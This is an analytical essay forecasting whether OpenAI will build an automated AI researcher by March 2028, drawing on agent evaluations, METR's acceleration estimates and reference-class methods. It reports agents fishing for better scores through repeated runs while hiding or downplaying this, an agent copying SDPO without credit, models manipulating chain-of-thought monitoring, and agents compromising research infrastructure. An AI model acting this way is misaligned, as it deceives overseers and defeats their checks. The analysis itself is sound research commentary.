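Epoch AI also tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

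Sol managed a small improvement, apparently by copying older methods. On a generous count it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. The figure falls to 15% at similar training times and without the part of the gain that Epoch AI ruled out of scope. The full report, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), puts Fable 5 at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

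Both agents made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5, which described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its own out. If people have to recheck every result a system reports, they are still doing much of the judging.

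Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, which made their task easier. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither fully solved the task. Fable 5 didn't match the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. So part of the agents' difficulty was in making an idea work, in addition to coming up with one.

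This comparison uses only one paper, and a published success is a demanding standard. Many human researchers who used 3,000 GPU-hours to look for a new training method would also end up with nothing worth publishing. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a broader task with no score to raise. It took the main research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables of data receives data that doesn't fit its assumptions. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, separate credits for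 GPU time and full internet access. Then an author from each original paper graded the agent's attempt as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their GPU systems and ran hundreds of experiments, and needed human help only with logistics, such as a bug in the agent software. The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own, but they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

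The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches to the detection problem and dropped them all within fourteen hours, mostly after small experiments on artificial data. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it was looking for did not exist. Its grader, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

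The agents also made poor use of good criticism. An AI reviewer built into the system never recommended accepting either paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking their experiments. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this, because developers could use a reliable AI reviewer to train better research agents. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer recognises good research or just rejects everything.

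A repeat of the detection study with GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own Codex software, went wrong in most of the same ways. Sol did find some realistic data to work with, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

These results warrant caution, partly because the study covers only two papers. The graders were co-authors of the study, had answered the same questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the attempts. Some of the study's designers also say they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. Still, they published the reviews, and the AI reviewers, which had no stake in human researchers' methods, reached similar verdicts.

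Kirgis and colleagues did not use Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test. If so, Sol's 15% better indicates what mid-2026 models could do, and it is also more relevant to OpenAI.

Some of these weaknesses may not last. Kirgis and colleagues cited an Epoch AI finding that leading models had not improved at a complex board game after 30 attempts. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* has since identified three models, two from Google and one from Anthropic, that improved substantially over ten games. Developers can probably also train models not to waste a budget or ignore a page limit. Poor judgement about evidence is probably harder to fix.

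Results on real work are less encouraging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. None of them met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its general index of AI ability. Epoch AI studies AI rather than building it, so its work differs from that of OpenAI's researchers, but the result shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short in a job.

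### How fast research is speeding up

The agents' failures in mid-2026 matter less if models are improving fast enough. The most detailed outside evidence on how fast they are improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

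METR's staff spent eleven weeks estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Then they compared how fast the models had improved since October 2025 with how fast they had improved from March 2024 to October 2025.

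On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably mattered in late 2025.

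If progress continued at 1.9 times the old rate, the 18 months to March 2028 would bring as much improvement as 34 months used to. At 1.4 times, they would bring about 25 months' worth. But METR measured well-specified tasks, which don't include choosing a research question. Press coverage often left out this limit. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said the company was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

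A company could also double its pace with many good interns and still depend on people for every important decision, so a faster laboratory doesn't necessarily have an automated researcher. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which would be especially useful for judging a 2028 goal. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so its assessment is worth more than a company's word, but readers have to trust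 METR's judgement.

The assessment also showed that a company's public account can differ from its private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that in August Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but it gave readers little idea how close the company was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

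METR's finding may carry over to OpenAI, because the two companies' models are close in ability and OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index and Fable 5.1 scores 164, while Fable 5.1 leads on software engineering by 167 to 164. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that OpenAI left this out of Sol's 81-page system card.

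So research at OpenAI is probably speeding up as well. But METR's figure of 1.9 describes one company over one year, and OpenAI may have started from a different pace or run into different bottlenecks, so the figure shouldn't be used directly to calculate OpenAI's schedule.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities needed for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve. By March 2028, evaluators may therefore have more trouble telling a very good intern from a researcher than they do now.

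People who study this disagree about whether faster progress on well-specified tasks will lead to automated research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, argue that it mostly won't. They expect agents to make AI systems cheaper and more efficient, because those gains are measurable, but they expect the parts of research that agents do badly to hold back the rest. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, instead emphasizes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

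Kapoor and Narayanan are right that agents do much worse when nobody can measure success automatically. But their argument is stronger against an explosion in AI progress than against OpenAI meeting its goal. OpenAI could choose projects with measurable results, such as making training cheaper, and an agent that carried out several large ones alone would arguably satisfy Pachocki's wording. The critics could still object, perhaps correctly, that the agent wasn't doing open-ended research.

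### What forecasters expect

In November 2026, independent forecasters moved their dates much earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. All of the update's authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest date gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

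That milestone is harder than OpenAI's, because a system could deliver larger projects on its own without matching the best researchers. If the AI Futures Project is right, the technology for OpenAI's goal should exist at least three months before the deadline. But another company might build it first, and OpenAI would not meet its own goal by buying access to a rival's system.

The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Those tasks extend far beyond AI research, so an automated researcher could arrive on time even if AI hadn't reached that level.

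Sentinel, another forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026). Superhuman AI is also a higher bar than a system that can run research projects. But "about 2028" includes the nine months of 2028 after OpenAI's March deadline, so Sentinel's date is less favourable to the goal than the AI Futures Project's.

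These forecasts are useful because the forecasters don't work for OpenAI and won't be embarrassed if it misses its goal, but they aren't entirely separate evidence. The AI Futures Project relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. If that was METR's estimate for Anthropic, published five days earlier, using both would count the same evidence twice. Some forecasters also moved their dates by years in a single revision, and they could move them back.

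### How OpenAI could delay the goal by choice

The AI Futures Project made an exception for a deliberate slowdown, and OpenAI had already slowed down that summer by pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. On 20 July, once it knew that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. Until 6 August, most of the computing for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models went to testing the new safety and security measures.

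A second set of restrictions began on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that Astra might have cyber capabilities that OpenAI classes as critical, the level that requires the strictest precautions under its safety framework. OpenAI then required staff to run Astra in more secure research environments. In the following week, GPU capacity for Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed. Capacity for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the drop.

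These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the capacity, and that the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers had found other uses for the chips. The restrictions may therefore have reduced OpenAI's overall research only slightly. That would be less reassuring about the March 2028 target if the automated researcher had to be the company's most capable model, because spare chips would do little to make up for losing access to that model.

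A two-week pause is a small part of 18 months. Losing half a year would take thirteen such pauses, each completely stopping work on the researcher. Longer restrictions could cause more delay, and OpenAI's chief scientist expects safety to hold back progress more and more.

In *An Alien Mind*, published the day OpenAI announced its intern, Pachocki wrote about the difficulty of monitoring advanced models and said he expected "general AI progress to increasingly be bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring." Companies often check a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. But Kahn explains that models such as Astra can manipulate that text, and some can complete complicated tasks without writing any.

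An automated researcher would make the problem worse. A person who checks an agent's work every few hours can catch some of what the monitoring misses. OpenAI wants to remove most of those checks, so it would need more confidence in its monitoring, but by Pachocki's account that confidence is falling. A system might therefore be capable of working alone for weeks before OpenAI was willing to let it.

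Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards. But he also thought the need for defensive systems was the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly, which Kahn calls a circular argument. The two views are consistent if OpenAI slows down only where it lacks safeguards, but it is hard to tell from them what OpenAI would do with a promising but poorly understood automated researcher in early 2028.

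On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that OpenAI and other laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

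Pachocki suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is roughly a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower scores being better. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

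Kaplan's last objection matters most for the 2028 goal. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so OpenAI might be able to build its automated researcher while staying within a perplexity limit. A broader measure, or a requirement to show that people could monitor the system over weeks of work, would be more likely to delay the project. As of early December, the proposal had not been adopted.

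If OpenAI slows down for safety and misses the March 2028 goal, the miss will still count, but it will be weaker evidence of how well the company forecasts research. OpenAI would, however, have an incentive to describe an ordinary research failure as a responsible delay. A pause it announces in 2027, along with the reason and the work affected, would be much easier to believe than one it first mentions after the deadline.

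## How much should the record change a forecast for March 2028?

OpenAI's record should change a forecast for March 2028 only slightly. It includes only a few research goals, they differ greatly from one another, and OpenAI set the oldest when AI was advancing far more slowly. The record is still worth using because people who judge a project only by its own details usually expect it to finish too soon.

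### The planning fallacy

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes two kinds of information a forecaster can use. Singular information is about the case itself, such as the author and plot of a new novel. Distributional information is about how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels usually sell. People tend to rely on singular information even when it is limited, and to neglect distributional information even when they have it. When they plan, they therefore underestimate how long the work will take, even if they have missed many earlier schedules. Kahneman and Tversky called this the planning fallacy.

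Wishful thinking explains some of it, but people also make the mistake when they know they will pay for it. Part of the reason is that a plan describes how things go right, and there are many ways for something to go wrong. If a project faces ten independent setbacks, each with a 7% chance of happening, its chance of avoiding them all is

0.93¹⁰ = 0.48

so a delay is slightly more likely than not, although each setback is unlikely.

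Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students when they would submit their honours theses. On average the students expected to take 33.9 more days and took 55.5, a slip ratio of 1.6. Only 30% finished by the date they gave. When asked to assume everything would go as badly as possible, they still predicted an average of only 48.6 days. The 55.5-day average leaves out four students who hadn't finished two semesters later, so the real delay was longer.

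The dates were too early but still informative, because students who gave later dates tended to finish later. The correlation was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match.

Outsiders can make the opposite mistake. In another of the experiments, students expected to finish a computer assignment in 5.5 days, observers who had read about them expected it to take 8.5, and it actually took 6.8. Anyone judging OpenAI by a list of its past misses could easily be too pessimistic.

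### Finding comparable cases

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy is now called reference class forecasting. A reference class is the set of past cases similar enough to a new one to inform a forecast about it. The forecaster finds out how those cases turned out, makes an intuitive estimate for the new case, and judges how well such intuitions usually predict results. She then moves her estimate toward the class average, moving it further the less reliable her intuition is.

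In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while similar books average 4,000. Given two manuscripts, the publisher could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Since guessing would be right 50% of the time, they convert the 80% into a reliability of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

They also suggested comparing very different projects by how far they overran, instead of by total cost. Slip ratios do this for time, so the same correction works on them. Suppose a reader who follows AI closely expects the automated researcher on time, a ratio of 1, and that comparable projects average 1.6, which is the ratio for both the students' theses and OpenAI's full Dota 2 game. If the reader could tell which of two research projects would slip more 80% of the time, the corrected ratio is

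1.6 + 0.6 × (1 − 1.6) = 1.24

OpenAI allowed itself about 29 months, so this gives 36 months, which end in late October 2028. A reader who was right only 60% of the time would have a reliability of 0.2 and should expect the goal to take 1.48 times as long as OpenAI allowed, until late May 2029.

The 1.6 is only a placeholder, because nobody has a good sample of projects like this one. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, have almost no comparable cases. The automated researcher has several possible reference classes, such as OpenAI's own research goals, large software projects and other AI companies' forecasts, and each would give a different answer. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it affects most theories of probability, not just those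 based on frequencies. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical methods can reduce the problem across many predictions made at once, but can't solve it for a single case.

A forecast should take past projects into account even if AI seems unlike anything before it. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) cites research on large IT projects in which managers who saw their project as unique were especially likely to go far over budget. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends using past cases for most forecasts but adds that they may not predict an extreme outcome without precedent. OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026 were such an outcome.

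### A base rate from three goals

Three of OpenAI's dated public goals are reasonably similar to the automated researcher. OpenAI aimed to beat professional Dota 2 players at The International in August 2018, and it beat the world champions seven and a half months late. It also aimed to solve the core problems of superintelligence alignment by July 2027. That goal isn't due yet, but it counts as a miss here because OpenAI is very unlikely to succeed. The third goal was to have an automated research intern by September 2026, which OpenAI met under the original wording.

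That is one hit in three, but a simple fraction is misleading with so few cases. A company that had met its only goal would appear certain to meet the next one. A rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century avoids this by adding one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss:

(hits + 1) ÷ (cases + 2) = (1 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.40

If goals met up to a year late also count, Dota is a hit and the estimate is (2 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.60. That is the estimated chance of meeting the goal by March 2029, not by March 2028.

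The choice of goals matters a great deal. The table shows the effect of removing one of the three or adding another from the private 2017 emails.

| Goals counted | Met on time | Met within a year of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Dota professionals, Superalignment, research intern | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Without Superalignment, which isn't due yet | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Without the intern, because the evidence is mostly OpenAI's | 0.25 | 0.50 |
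| Without Dota, because it is so old | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With the robot hand and the Rubik's Cube added | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| With the one-on-one Dota bot added | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A scorer could defend any of these rows. Even if everyone agreed on the first row, three cases are too few to estimate OpenAI's underlying success rate precisely. Under the rule's assumptions, there is a 90% chance that the rate is between about 10% and 75%.

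The rule also gives a way to see how far the record should move someone who already has a forecast. Suppose other evidence points to a 70% chance of success, and the reader trusts that evidence as much as ten past cases. It then counts as seven hits in ten, and adding OpenAI's one hit in three gives

(7 + 1) ÷ (10 + 3) = 0.62

The record has lowered the forecast by eight points. If the other evidence carried only as much weight as two cases, the forecast would fall to 0.48. A reader who knows a lot about AI research should therefore change her forecast less than someone who has read only the headlines.

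All of this assumes that every goal has the same chance of success, which OpenAI's capability predictions make doubtful. Of the 17 that can be scored, six came true on time, which gives a probability of 0.37 under Laplace's rule. But only one of the 12 from 2017 and 2018 came true on time, which gives 0.14, while all five since 2021 did, which gives 0.86. The recent five are more relevant to AI in 2028, but they overlap, and most had nearer deadlines or were for something less demanding than an automated researcher.

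### What the announcement adds

The fact that OpenAI announced the goal is evidence too, because a company is more likely to publish a date it expects to meet. Start at even odds. Suppose OpenAI would publish such a goal with probability 0.9 if it were on track, and 0.6 if it were not. The announcement multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two:

1 × (0.9 ÷ 0.6) = 1.5

The odds are now 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

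Those inputs are illustrative, and nobody outside OpenAI can measure them. The most useful evidence would be a list of OpenAI's internal research goals showing which ones it announced. If OpenAI usually kept doubtful goals private, the 0.6 might be 0.3, and the announcement would raise the chance to 75%. If it announced nearly every large ambition, the 0.6 might be 0.85, and the chance would rise only to 51%.

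OpenAI seems to keep some wild ambitions private. Sutskever made his boldest forecast, that robotics would be solved within three years, in a private email. But Altman and Pachocki hedged the 2028 goal so heavily that they risked little by announcing it. They were also looking 29 months ahead and may not have known whether they were on track, in which case we couldn't learn that from the announcement.

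The three goals behind the base rate of 0.40 were all public, so that figure already describes how OpenAI does on goals it chooses to announce, and the announcement is no reason to raise it. Raising an estimate because of the announcement makes sense only if the estimate came from elsewhere, such as independent tests of AI agents.

OpenAI's later statement that it is making "strong progress" toward the researcher deserves even less weight, because a company that hadn't given up on the goal would probably say this in almost any situation.

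### Two forecasts, two judges

A forecast for March 2028 also has to specify who will judge the result. OpenAI might declare that it has an automated researcher, and an outside judge might disagree. If there is a 75% chance that OpenAI declares success and a 60% chance that the judge agrees once it has, the chance of both is

0.75 × 0.60 = 0.45

These numbers are made up, but two forecasters could agree on all of them and still publish 75% and 45% for what sounds like the same event.

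OpenAI could more easily declare that it had met the 2028 goal if it used one of its later, less demanding descriptions of the system. A judge who applied the original wording might disagree, or might lack the evidence to decide. In September, OpenAI promised to keep reporting on its progress, but also to balance openness against security and the protection of proprietary information.

OpenAI might also have a system that outsiders would accept but hold off on declaring success, perhaps because it couldn't yet monitor the system well enough to let it work alone. This seems less likely, given how promptly the company announced the intern.

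Judges can disagree about whether a prediction came true even when the evidence is public. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a tally of well-known predictions, had settled five by early September and marked only one as a hit, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One of the four misses was Altman's prediction that agents might join the workforce in 2025, which is arguably too vague to score. Excluding it would raise the estimated chance of a hit under Laplace's rule from 0.29 to 0.33. The researcher goal could cause the same kind of dispute because its terms are undefined.

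### Why publish a date at all?

OpenAI had several possible reasons to name a month for its automated researcher, and most of them favour an early one.

Pachocki said the target dates were for planning. Managers often choose ambitious dates to get people to work faster, so a planning date can be earlier than the one they expect. But a company also has reason to avoid unrealistic dates, because reserving chips and staff for a system that isn't ready wastes a lot of money. Deadlines can also help people finish on time. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said they finished about three quarters of their projects on the due date. Deadlines help less with discoveries than with essays, because working longer hours doesn't reliably produce a new idea.

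Recruitment encourages a laboratory to set an earlier date. Ambitious researchers want to be where the breakthrough happens, and few would join a laboratory because it expected to succeed in 2040. Leike's remark that the compute pledge helped to keep staff shows that a promise can help with staffing whether or not the company fulfils it.

Investors have a similar effect, because they would profit sooner if the automated researcher arrived sooner. People who study large building projects distinguish honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, in which planners deliberately give low estimates to get approval. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* notes that both can be present in the same project and that some cases fall between them. Nothing public shows that OpenAI misrepresented its 2028 date, but its leaders' interests could still have affected it if they chose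 the earlier end of a range they honestly believed. Investors who return for later funding rounds can check old dates, which limits how optimistic a company's dates can be.

How policy interests affect the dates a company announces depends on what it wants from governments. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that it and other companies should be required to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. Kahn reported that Pachocki was calling for mandatory safety rules the same weekend. An early date makes rules like these seem urgent. A company that mainly feared tighter regulation would want the public to think automated research was far away.

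A public warning should also be early. If OpenAI thought there was a 25% chance of an automated researcher by March 2028, it would be reasonable to tell people to prepare for that date, even though one probably wouldn't exist by then. This motive is honest, but it makes the date a poor guide to what OpenAI considers most likely. OpenAI said in September that people everywhere needed to understand where AI was heading, so warning them was at least part of its purpose by then.

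These motives are a reason to expect OpenAI to meet its March 2028 goal somewhat late, but they don't show how late. Other factors must also affect how accurate its dates are, because OpenAI had much the same motives when it predicted significant discoveries from 2028 onward, and those came well before then.

### How other forecasters did

OpenAI's leaders look better when compared with others who were forecasting AI at the same time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders, the public and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly the only group that overestimated it, and only slightly.

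Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that Todd joined in August 2025. Most of its superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). They earned that ranking by forecasting geopolitics, where a good forecaster can often assume that next year will look much like this one.

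| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

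On both tests, Todd expected more than most forecasters. He explains that AI progress sped up after 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed about halfway between the old pace and the new one. Kahneman and Tversky would have advised roughly the same, but it was a mistake because the average for the reference class was changing.

The worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 published AI researchers was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

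Other forecasters have also underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* revisits its author's mid-January predictions, one of which already looked much too cautious by early March. But forecasts aren't always too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looks back six years later at a 2016 survey in which 352 AI experts dated 32 milestones, and finds that their forecasts were, on the whole, "just right". So the underestimates of 2025 and 2026 may not continue into 2028.

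Todd's comparison also favours company leaders by allowing them some delay, whereas AI Forecast Ledger marks a prediction as missed if it hasn't come true by its date. The misses it lists include forecasts by Elon Musk and by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The two accounts are compatible, because a leader whose predictions always come true a few months late will miss every date but still be a better guide than a forecaster who is off by decades.

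Todd says a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This is hard to apply to a goal set 29 months ahead. If leaders tend to be up to a year late, the researcher should arrive between March 2028 and March 2029, but if they tend to take up to three times as long as they say, it could arrive as late as January 2033.

Errors usually grow with the length of the forecast. When Buehler and colleagues gave students two weeks for an assignment instead of one, the students' predictions were off by 2.7 days instead of 1.1. But tripling OpenAI's 29 months would ignore how much faster AI research has become. A forecast that covered several years is a better guide.

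The *AI 2027* scenario described very rapid progress from 2025 through 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, raised the figure to about 75% in July, and by October Todd put it at 70% to 90%. At Todd's range, work planned for 29 months would take 32 to 41 months, which would move OpenAI's AI researcher from March 2028 to between July 2028 and April 2029. The comparison is rough because the scenario has progress accelerating sharply in 2027, and it is too early to know whether that part was right.
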